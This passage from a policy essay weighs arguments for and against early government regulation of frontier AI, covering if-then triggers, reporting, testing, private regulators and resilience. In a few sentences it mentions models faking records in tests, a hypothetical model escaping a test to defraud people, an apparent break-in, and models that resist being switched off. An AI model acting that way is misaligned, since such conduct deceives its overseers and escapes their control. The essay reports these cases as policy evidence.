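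### The argument from lead times

*Radical Optionality* argues for urgency because governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft powers that officials can adapt. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss the best time to act. Fast growth makes this worse, because forecasters tend to assume that a steep trend is about to level off. The International Energy Agency assumed this about solar power for over a decade, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. At that rate, a problem triples in size during a five-year project to deal with it.

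Some preparations shorten the wait much more than others. In a hypothetical case, a government needs two years to hire testers, two to build secure computers for them, two to pass a law, and one more to write detailed rules under it. If it starts hiring, building and legislating at the same time, it will be ready in three years, because the rules have to wait for the law. Already having the testers and computers would not shorten that time, but already having the law would cut it to two years.

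The available evidence also suggests that laws and technical standards take longer to develop than testing capacity. AISI published tests of leading models' safeguards in May 2024, about six months after the British government founded it. European standards organisations missed their April 2025 deadline, and British ministers still haven't produced the AI bill they announced in July 2024. A determined government can apparently start testing within months, so the lead-time argument is strongest for laws and standards. This is a problem for a strategy that postpones the most important laws. Winter and Bullock partly address it by proposing that governments pass flexible laws early, including if-then rules that bind developers only after a trigger.

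### What governments would do now

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give the government information. Transparency requirements would let academics and campaigners study whatever companies can safely publish. Reporting requirements would send the more sensitive details to a federal office, since most states couldn't store or use them securely. Independent audits would come later.

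Winter and Bullock describe the burden of the reporting rule proposed under Biden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. But the companies would also have to collect and check the information. If that took ten employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. This is a real cost, but it would hardly slow down AI development. AI companies that commented on the rule asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea.

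Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who warn a federal agency of a substantial and specific danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone, so an employee who objected would have had no violation to report.

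They would support testing by writing CAISI into law, giving it more money and a broader mandate, and subsidising independent evaluators. They also want the government to publish detailed security standards for AI companies, because it can't control how people use a model after a foreign power has stolen a copy. The standards would be voluntary, but the government could require them in its contracts, as the Department of Defense does with its cybersecurity certification scheme. Companies that depend on federal contracts might then have little choice but to comply.

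Winter and Bullock put the most weight on hiring. They want governments to employ more experts than current government duties require. Bullock (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, mentions that Meta has offered AI researchers pay packages worth at least a billion dollars. Governments can't compete on pay, but they can hire faster and make it easier to borrow people from companies and universities. A reserve corps of private-sector experts could advise the government in an emergency. The EU could resist pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

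Laws would also let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. The EU's AI Act lets officials change some details, but it assigns duties by model, not by company, so developers can't always tell whether a modified model counts as a new one with duties of its own. An updatable definition also means a growing company can't be sure which rules will apply to it next year.

### State laws and federal preemption

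In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years, later cut to five. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed this preemption of state laws because no federal law existed to replace the ones it would have blocked. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or pass a federal replacement.

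They think the federal government should eventually regulate frontier AI, since companies sell the models nationwide. But they would have Congress settle its own policy first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. A single bill could create federal transparency duties and replace the state versions. If Congress wanted no rules in some area, it could decide that openly, as it did for airlines in 1978.

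Supporters of broad preemption fear that companies will face fifty different sets of duties. Winter and Bullock call this worry almost purely hypothetical, and so far they seem to be right. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, for example, but a company that meets New York's shorter one will usually meet both. Illinois's audit requirement is harder to dismiss, because one state could impose it on developers that serve the whole country.

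### Spending almost without limit

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. They argue that because AI may be the most important invention in history, a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of doing some good would be worth it a thousand times over.

Whether it would depends on how much good the measure might do, which they don't estimate. Suppose $100 trillion is at stake, roughly a year of the world's output, and a measure has a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome by a fraction f. Its expected value is

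0.05 × f × $100 trillion = f × $5 trillion.

A $100 million programme breaks even if f is 0.002 per cent, which is easy to believe of a good testing body. It would need an f of 2 per cent to repay its cost a thousand times over, while a $100 billion programme would need 2 per cent just to break even. The argument easily justifies giving CAISI many times its present budget, but it gets weaker as the sums grow. Assuming that far more than $100 trillion is at stake would strengthen it, but, as with infinite losses, the argument would then justify almost any expense.

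The money for the programme could also be spent on other things. Preventing pandemics or nuclear war could pass the same 5 per cent test, and a rival AI programme might have a 10 per cent chance of helping. The test also leaves out harm. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping and a 5 per cent chance of doing equal damage has no expected benefit, even before counting its cost. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but if officials can say only that a measure has a 5 per cent chance of helping, they probably can't rule out an equal chance of harm.

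A government that doubles its budget for AI experts next year won't get twice as many until somebody has trained more. Suppose an agency spends $40 million a year on 100 experts, and 60 of them come from companies' safety teams or from independent evaluators like METR. Society then has only 40 more people working on AI safety, at $1 million each a year, and METR has lost staff whom Winter and Bullock also want governments to support. The hiring might still be worthwhile, because officials can use their knowledge to enforce the law.

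Political capital is limited too. By Winter and Bullock's own figure, five separate laws on reporting, whistleblowers, testing, hiring and security would have made up almost a fifth of everything Congress passed in 2023. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill for federal AI evaluations, but people in Washington have treated it as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing.

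### No-regret actions

Jack Clark of Anthropic drew a similar line between preparing and restricting in March 2025. In his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, he listed "no regret" actions that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040:

- building up independent testing of AI models
- helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity
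- making AI companies more secure

He then listed actions that people would regret if powerful AI came late. Mandatory testing before release would slow development and might provoke a backlash. Extreme security would make life miserable for people working in AI companies, and they might later abandon it. Anyone who loudly publicised a danger that never appeared would find it harder to be taken seriously the next time.

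Someone who thinks AI is already developing too fast might well regret the new chip factories on Clark's first list. His discussion of security qualifies Winter and Bullock's claim that their measures cost companies very little. Ordinary protection against thieves is cheap compared with what a model is worth, but protection against a foreign intelligence service might mean searching staff and cutting computers off from the internet.

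Clark also asked whether no-regret actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being sufficient once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Both positions therefore depend on someone recognizing when preparation is no longer enough. Anthropic decided fairly quickly that this point had come, moving from publication duties in 2024 to mandatory outside testing, which Clark had classed as a regrettable action, in June 2026.

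### How triggers work and how they fail

If-then rules are meant to settle in advance when restrictions should begin. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or even development until they are ready.

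Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The hypothetical attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (more than 10 per cent, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

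People who disagree about when or whether AI will become dangerous can all accept such a rule, because it requires safeguards once the dangerous capability appears, even if that is next year. If the capability never appears, the rule costs little more than the tests.

Legislators can easily choose the wrong trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment that someone might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this, or come close, and the post calls on companies to pause. But one could equally conclude that the trigger was too vague, since a model that clumsily fakes a record in a test would meet it. A trigger can also cover the wrong activity, as a rule limited to releases would have done in the Hugging Face attack.

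Karnofsky concedes that the risks people prepare for may not turn out to be the important ones. If-then rules also suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents. Karnofsky (2024) suggests in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that releasing risk management practices early and improving them repeatedly may be the best way to develop them fast enough. A company can revise its policy every few months, but a legislature usually can't, which is another reason to let an agency update the details.

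Even a well-chosen trigger needs a reliable test. For the weapons tripwire, researchers have to use harmless substitutes or written questions, which are usually much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the real task, though it may have failed only because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the real task is harder and the model may have memorised the answers.

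Laboratory trials are more realistic, but small ones are imprecise. Suppose a regulator had used the tasks in the February 2026 novice trial as a proxy for the weapons tripwire and set the limit at a 10 per cent success rate. The models would have passed, because only four of 77 people succeeded. But even if the true success rate were 10 per cent, a group of that size would produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten.

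Errors also matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, and miss 10 dangerous ones. Karnofsky recommends adding a buffer by requiring safeguards when a model seems close to the tripwire. If this raised the detection rate to 96 per cent but also flagged 30 per cent of harmless models, the test would miss only 2 dangerous models but flag 285 harmless ones.

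Finally, a model can reach the trigger when nobody has the authority to respond. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, an early version of OpenAI's safety framework ruled out further development of any model that still scored "critical" with its safeguards in place. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking and released it with its full hacking abilities restricted. The restrictions may have been good enough, but OpenAI itself had written the rule, run the test and judged the safeguards, and it is unclear which American official could have overruled it.

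A company can also change its own trigger for pausing. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready, but its current policy makes a slowdown depend on what its rivals do. Karnofsky had suggested including such an escape clause in early voluntary commitments, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. He thought only regulation, and probably international agreements, could solve the problem in the long run. In 2024 he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments, but that the practices might be mature enough to regulate in about two years.

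### Who decides

Bullock admits he can't promise that everyone will agree on when regulation has become necessary. A reader of his article replied that building the capacity to act is separate from deciding when to use it, and that deciding is the harder problem.

One option is to let the testers decide when restrictions should begin. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) recommends a treaty that would take effect when AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide where that point is. A reader objected that this left the crucial details for later. Scientists would also have to decide how much risk society should accept, which is a political question. The Commons committee's plan avoids this problem by leaving that decision to ministers.

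An independent commission could make the decision less political, but this may be difficult in the United States. Another of Bullock's readers pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A president who had promised never to slow AI down could probably dismiss a commissioner who wanted to.

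Legislators can also choose whether a hesitant minister leaves a flagged model in use, because restrictions need a signed order, or keeps it off the market, because they begin automatically. In the example above, about 70 per cent of the models that the test flagged were harmless, even without a buffer, so an indefinite automatic halt would usually be a mistake. An automatic halt of 60 days, which a minister could end early or legislators could extend, would limit the harm from a false alarm and give experts time to look more closely.

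### Temptation and democratic control

A government with more power to regulate may be quicker to use it. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and compare it to a person with a hammer seeing nails everywhere. They reply that reporting duties and testing staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave a large expansion of emergency powers off their list because a government could turn such powers against its opponents.

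Their reply works well for the measures on their list, since reading test results doesn't give an official the power to block a model, but it works less well for the authority that would make those measures useful in an emergency. If legislators create that authority in advance, officials may be tempted to use it, but waiting leaves the country with the long lead time that Winter and Bullock warn about. A dormant power that only a published test result can activate seems a reasonable compromise, provided the test is good enough.

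Flexible rules also weaken democratic control. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and let people comment on it. Skipping that step saves time but shuts the public out. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much rule-making Congress can hand over to agencies. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take over AI development in a panic, with hardly any public debate. Legislators could keep more control by letting an agency update a technical threshold but deciding themselves what happens when a model crosses it.

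### Private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving most of the regulatory work to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which organisation to use. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model couldn't sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

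Companies might choose the most lenient private regulator, so Ball would let the commission revoke a regulator's licence for negligence. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a careless regulator.

Ball distrusts a central government regulator partly because so many groups would lobby it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and could press a single agency to make AI less useful. Governments are also slow to adopt new technology, and AI regulators will need it. And Congress often fails to fund things that both parties support. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan support but lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems. This example is strong evidence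 against expecting the almost unlimited spending that Winter and Bullock want. However, Ball doesn't consider hiring a special weakness of governments, because the British and American testing institutes had recruited good people.

Winter and Bullock like much of Ball's plan but argue that it still needs a capable public office. The commission needs some of the same scarce experts to recognise a bad audit. Private organisations also can't force an unwilling company to follow their standards in an emergency. The threat of revocation may be weak because there are few frontier developers. If eight of them used three private regulators, revoking one regulator's licence could strip two or three of the country's most important AI companies of protection at once, and a nervous commission might prefer to overlook the regulator's negligence.

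Ball's protection also doesn't cover harm from a company's own use of its models. He said OpenAI should probably be liable if, for example, one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people online. His scheme would therefore have left OpenAI open to claims over the Hugging Face break-in, though the chance of being sued didn't prevent it.

### Convenience and delay

The approach suits AI companies, since they would face few restrictions for now and much of what they would publish is already public. The Future of Life Institute's podcast with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* (2026), has a chapter on this worry. In his AI Frontiers article, Bullock expects companies to benefit from a more capable government. If the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer officials who can write a narrow rule to those who can only write a crude one.

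A policy can be good for both the companies and the public, but company support is more suspicious when it extends only to measures that give the government information it already has. Requiring companies to publish their existing safety policies is mostly a measure of this kind, whereas whistleblower protection can give the government new information, because employees can reveal what their employer would rather hide.

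People who want strict rules immediately have a different complaint, that governments will use preparation as an excuse for delay. A critic quoted in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* summed up the conditional treaty as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Governments will always have another test to improve or another expert to hire, and each year of preparation gives companies more customers and more influence over the eventual law.

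Winter and Bullock reply that even people who want strict rules should support their measures, because a treaty banning frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock adds that their approach would be better than the status quo. Both points are fair, but they assume that a modest law doesn't make a strict one less likely. Britain's experience suggests that modest measures might have that effect, since AISI's voluntary access to models may have made ministers feel less need for a bill. In the earlier numerical example, preparing was worthwhile only because it made timely legislation more likely.

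A government could guard against this by publishing a draft of the restrictive law when it funds the testers and setting a date for legislators to vote on it. If the test results were reassuring by then, legislators could vote it down.

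## The case against early action on speculative risks

Winter and Bullock expect governments to need restrictions eventually, but would hold them back until then. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, think governments should try to make such restrictions unnecessary. In 2025 they argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet, general-purpose technologies that took a long time to change the economy. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they discuss what governments should do.

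### Extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor use "extraordinary intervention" to mean government action with one or more of three features. It restricts an activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, as when a company can't sell a tool because a criminal might misuse it. And it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure needs a stronger justification if it has more of these features.

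The table applies the three features to measures that governments have adopted or considered.

| Measure | Restricts before harm is shown | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses ordinary lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency law | Hardly, since developers only publish and report | Slightly | No |
| Voluntary testing under the June 2026 executive order | No | Slightly | Yes, but it compels nobody |
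| Licensing by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive order stopping a release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most advocates of early action want legislatures to pass laws, so the third objection applies less to them than to a president who acts without waiting for Congress. The first two objections apply fully to licensing but hardly at all to disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor include disclosure, auditing and legal protection for outside researchers among the measures both sides can support.

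Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons with inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force. This worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best ones. To keep criminals from getting a dangerous ability, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to the companies' own models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

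A delay of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and it released a model of the same class to the public two months later, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), a briefing for Congress. If a company with good security staff fixes half of its remaining weaknesses every month, it has a quarter of them left after two months. A hospital that needs a year to fix half would still have 89 per cent. A delay therefore mainly protects organisations that can fix weaknesses quickly, and restrictions are worth more if governments also help those that can't, such as the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their objection to permanently banning an ability that will soon be cheap to obtain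 is sound, but it does not rule out a short delay.

They also draw on the history of encryption. The US government once limited exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read all private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

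The comparison with encryption is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. The public has also sometimes accepted new state powers after a new technology caused harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that the FBI expanded its surveillance.

### Resilience

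Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Governments that rely on it make the likely victims harder to hurt instead of regulating AI companies.

To defend against cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor want security experts to carry out planned attacks, using AI, on schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies, so that each can fix the flaws the experts find. They also want bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw, to cover more than technology companies' products. To defend against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology, using AI to assess which new compounds are risky, and tracking who can get dangerous materials. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these controls. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well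 as information, and the authorities can intervene at each point.

The evidence for resilience comes mainly from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes, which reveals flaws faster than any person could. Criminals could download fuzzers as easily as anyone else, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such adjustments have been painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

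A fuzzer only finds flaws, however. A person still has to work out how to exploit them, get into the network and move between machines. AISI has watched models do all of this in undefended networks, so defenders now face a larger change than they did with fuzzers. Resilience also helps less against loss of control, because people can recover from a disaster only if they are still in charge afterwards.

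### Thompson's reply

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he calls their 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI and then asks what follows if it is wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas an AI that can write its own code might build a better AI, which would build a better one still.

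His argument for stronger action rests on emergent capabilities, which are abilities that a model's developers neither planned nor predicted. As Narayanan and Kapoor quote him, treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep products off the market if they are too dangerous. Emergent capabilities are a problem for resilience because a government can't strengthen a target that nobody has thought of. It can screen DNA orders, for example, only because it knows that somebody might order a pathogen. A rule that keeps untested models off the market also gives some protection against dangers nobody has foreseen.

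Some researchers doubt that abilities emerge suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from the way people score the tests. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated attack on a company, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model finishes the whole task 3 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, it finishes 38 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. Counting only complete attacks can therefore make steady progress on each step look like a sudden jump.

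This answers part of Thompson's argument, because officials who measured the steps could have seen the jump coming. But a company under attack cares only about whether the whole attack succeeds, and that can change quickly even when progress on the individual steps is smooth. The finding therefore supports more testing, whichever side is right about restrictions.

The two sides also disagree about what makes a risk speculative. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk speculative if it might in fact be zero and further research could show whether it is. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, they could settle the question by measuring its path more precisely. An analyst who gives a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war can't settle the question by research, because war depends on decisions nobody has made yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*,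 a reply from 2026, quotes this distinction and argues that the danger from AI is more like nuclear war than the asteroid.

Each comparison fits some of the risks. Researchers may be able to find out whether a particular training method produces models that resist being switched off, so waiting for their results makes sense if they will come soon. But nobody can find out in advance whether a criminal gang will use a capable model to attack a power grid. Although more research may improve defences against that kind of risk, legislators won't learn from it whether the defences are needed.

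### Who would build resilience

A president can restrict a handful of companies with a signature, but to make a country resilient, Narayanan and Kapoor write, the government must pass laws, find money, get its agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems, and quickly tell a large number of organisations how to protect themselves. They say the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks. They blame decades of added procedure and veto points, and suspect that this weakness is one reason extraordinary intervention looks attractive. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing.

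Their alternative therefore needs premise 4 as much as licensing does, though it needs a different kind of competence. It is also expensive. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 school districts. If one security review cost $100,000 (an invented figure), reviewing each of them once would cost $1.9 billion, not including the cost of fixing any problems. That is 190 times the yearly budget of the federal body that tests AI models.

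Resilience has an advantage when governments perform badly. If officials help only half of a country's hospitals defend against attacks, those hospitals are still safer. Attackers can look for the hospitals that nobody has helped, so the country may get less than half of the protection, but it still gets some. With licensing, a single dangerous model that officials fail to stop may be enough to cause the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call restriction brittle for a similar reason, since a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

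This is a strong argument for spending on resilience whatever else a government does, but a much weaker one for relying on resilience alone, because that depends on legislators funding it. A member of Congress who votes against licensing and calls for better hospital security instead also has to vote for the hospitals' budget.

### Permissionless innovation

Other critics object to early rules for almost any technology. Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless somebody can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thought society could deal with most problems afterwards, through the courts, competition and changing habits. He also warned that lawmakers who plan around worst-case scenarios could prevent the greatest benefits.

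The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* turns this burden of proof into a procedure. The institute is a free-market think tank, and its four steps come from guidance that American agencies are already supposed to follow:

1. Demonstrate that a problem exists.
2. Define the desired outcome.
3. List the alternative solutions.
4. Rank them.

For the first step, the problem has to be substantial and usually systemic, not just a few striking examples, and officials should look for its cause. For instance, if a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of one race, a rule that makes auditors correct each mistake leaves the system as biased as before, while better training data might solve it. The institute accepts that some AI rules will be necessary. But it thinks companies often correct their own faults faster and more precisely than a regulator would, and it says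 most proposals lack both evidence of a problem and evidence that the remedy works.

Some advocates of regulation concede much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that regulations commonly backfire, especially for fast-changing technologies, and that there is some chance the sceptics are right about the risks. He therefore wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

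Learning from mistakes works well when they are small, visible and correctable, but badly for rare disasters. If a type of catastrophe happened once every 20 years on average, a legislature that wanted to see three before calling the problem systemic would wait about 60 years. The first of the institute's four steps therefore sets too high a standard for the gravest risks, unless legislators accept tests and near misses as evidence. The third and fourth steps are harder to argue with, because anyone who proposes a licensing agency should be able to explain why liability, security standards or a reporting duty wouldn't work as well.

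Pethokoukis (2026) writes in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that Claude Mythos Preview changed the political debate but not the right answer. His title suggests that one can oppose licensing and still want the public to know how models perform.

### The record of early and late rules

Critics of early regulation often cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, as Winter and Bullock do. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of music. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that let people copy an original but not its copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank tapes. The law left out ordinary computers. By the end of the decade people were using them to copy music and share it online, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player.

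The law did little good, but it also did little harm, because few consumers had wanted digital tape. Legislators made the mistake of regulating the device that happened to worry people at the time. Laws that define frontier AI by training computation could fail in the same way if developers find other ways to make models more capable.

The early internet is Thierer's favourite example of successful light regulation. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, and in 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce. American companies came to dominate the industry. The hands-off policy probably helped, but so did a large home market, good universities and plenty of investors, and nobody can test how the industry would have done under stricter rules. The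 policy also had drawbacks. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and even Narayanan and Kapoor find it plausible that government action on security could have reduced the harm.

Nuclear power is a more serious case, because too much caution may have led to deaths. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that accidents and air pollution kill about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 for each terawatt-hour from nuclear power, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so roughly 200 more people die each year if a country burns coal instead. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, partly because safety rules had made them slower and more expensive to build.

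Nuclear power declined for other reasons too. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates were high, and utilities managed many projects badly. They had begun to cancel orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Licensing itself didn't stop the industry, which had grown quickly in the 1960s when licences were already mandatory. Requirements that changed after construction had begun did more damage. An AI regulator could cause a similar problem by changing its safety tests after a company had spent a billion dollars on training a model.

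*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in two volumes (2001 and 2013), collects cases of the opposite mistake, acting too late. A British factory inspector warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain didn't complete its ban until 1999. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which people had accused governments of regulating a danger that wasn't there. They found only four real false alarms: food irradiation, saccharin, a maize disease, and the American response to swine flu in 1976. In the other cases, the risk was real, scientists were still undecided, governments had never regulated it, or the accusation failed for some other reason.

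The low figure of four in 88 doesn't measure how often early warnings turn out to be wrong. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, 50 of which are right, and governments ignore half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. A historian who studies disasters will find the 25 correct warnings that governments ignored, and may conclude that governments should have listened. She won't come across the 475 ignored warnings that were wrong, because nothing happened. Critics' lists of needless rules have the opposite bias, because they can't show the disasters that early laws prevented. To avoid handpicked cases, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compared precaution in Europe and the United States using 100 risks drawn at random from a list of nearly 3,000. They found little overall difference.

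Many of the agency's cases are also weak evidence about speculative risks. Doctors had good evidence about asbestos by the 1930s, so for most of the century British governments were ignoring harm that had already happened. The ozone layer is a better precedent for early action. Two chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But other scientists could check the chemists' theory, and spray cans were easy to replace.

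The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme shows how early action on a speculative risk can go wrong. After a soldier at an army base died of swine flu that February, the government feared a pandemic like that of 1918 and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government, criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread would still have protected people, and a false alarm would have cost only money.

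### Rules that protect large companies

Some objections concern who gains from regulation. CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said companies wanting both new regulations and an exemption from competition law were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". He spoke a few days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for rival developers to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, but he gave this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

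Rules can protect large companies because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. A licence application that cost $20 million would take 4 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. It would take about 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which Harris and Cho put at more than $47 billion a year as of May 2026. Something similar happened after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the market 17 per cent more concentrated.

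Many of the laws and proposals for frontier AI avoid this problem by exempting small developers. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to established companies from the start, but to a new competitor only once it earns $500 million a year. An audit also costs little compared with training a frontier model. A month before his September remarks, Ferguson himself called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He saw greater risks to competition in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

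His suspicion is therefore weak against disclosure duties that exempt small firms, stronger against licences that every developer must buy, and strongest against the exemption from competition law. Companies that may lawfully agree to slow down could also agree to keep prices high or to delay a product that threatens them all, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish these agreements from ones about safety. If governments grant an exemption at all, it should cover only safety, and an official should attend the talks.

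### Competition with China

Critics also argue that a country that restrains its own developers hands the lead to its rivals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute warns that hasty rules could put the United States at a disadvantage, and notes that China's Communist Party wants to lead the world in AI for economic and military reasons. People who fear AI can share this worry. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of AI's direction and not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

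How much of its lead a country loses by regulating AI depends on what the rule delays. If the government takes six weeks to test each model before its release, customers get it six weeks later, but the developer can train the next one in the meantime. A one-year halt on training would use up any lead of less than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. If so, a country that halted alone would probably fall behind, unless its rivals had been keeping up largely by copying its work and so slowed down too.

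The objection is therefore strong against a halt by one country but weak against reporting and testing. It doesn't apply to security standards, since a company that protects its models from theft also protects its country's lead. China has its own AI rules, including some on personal data and disinformation, so its developers also face restrictions.

A government can also damage its own companies without passing any AI law. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

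### Abuse of state power

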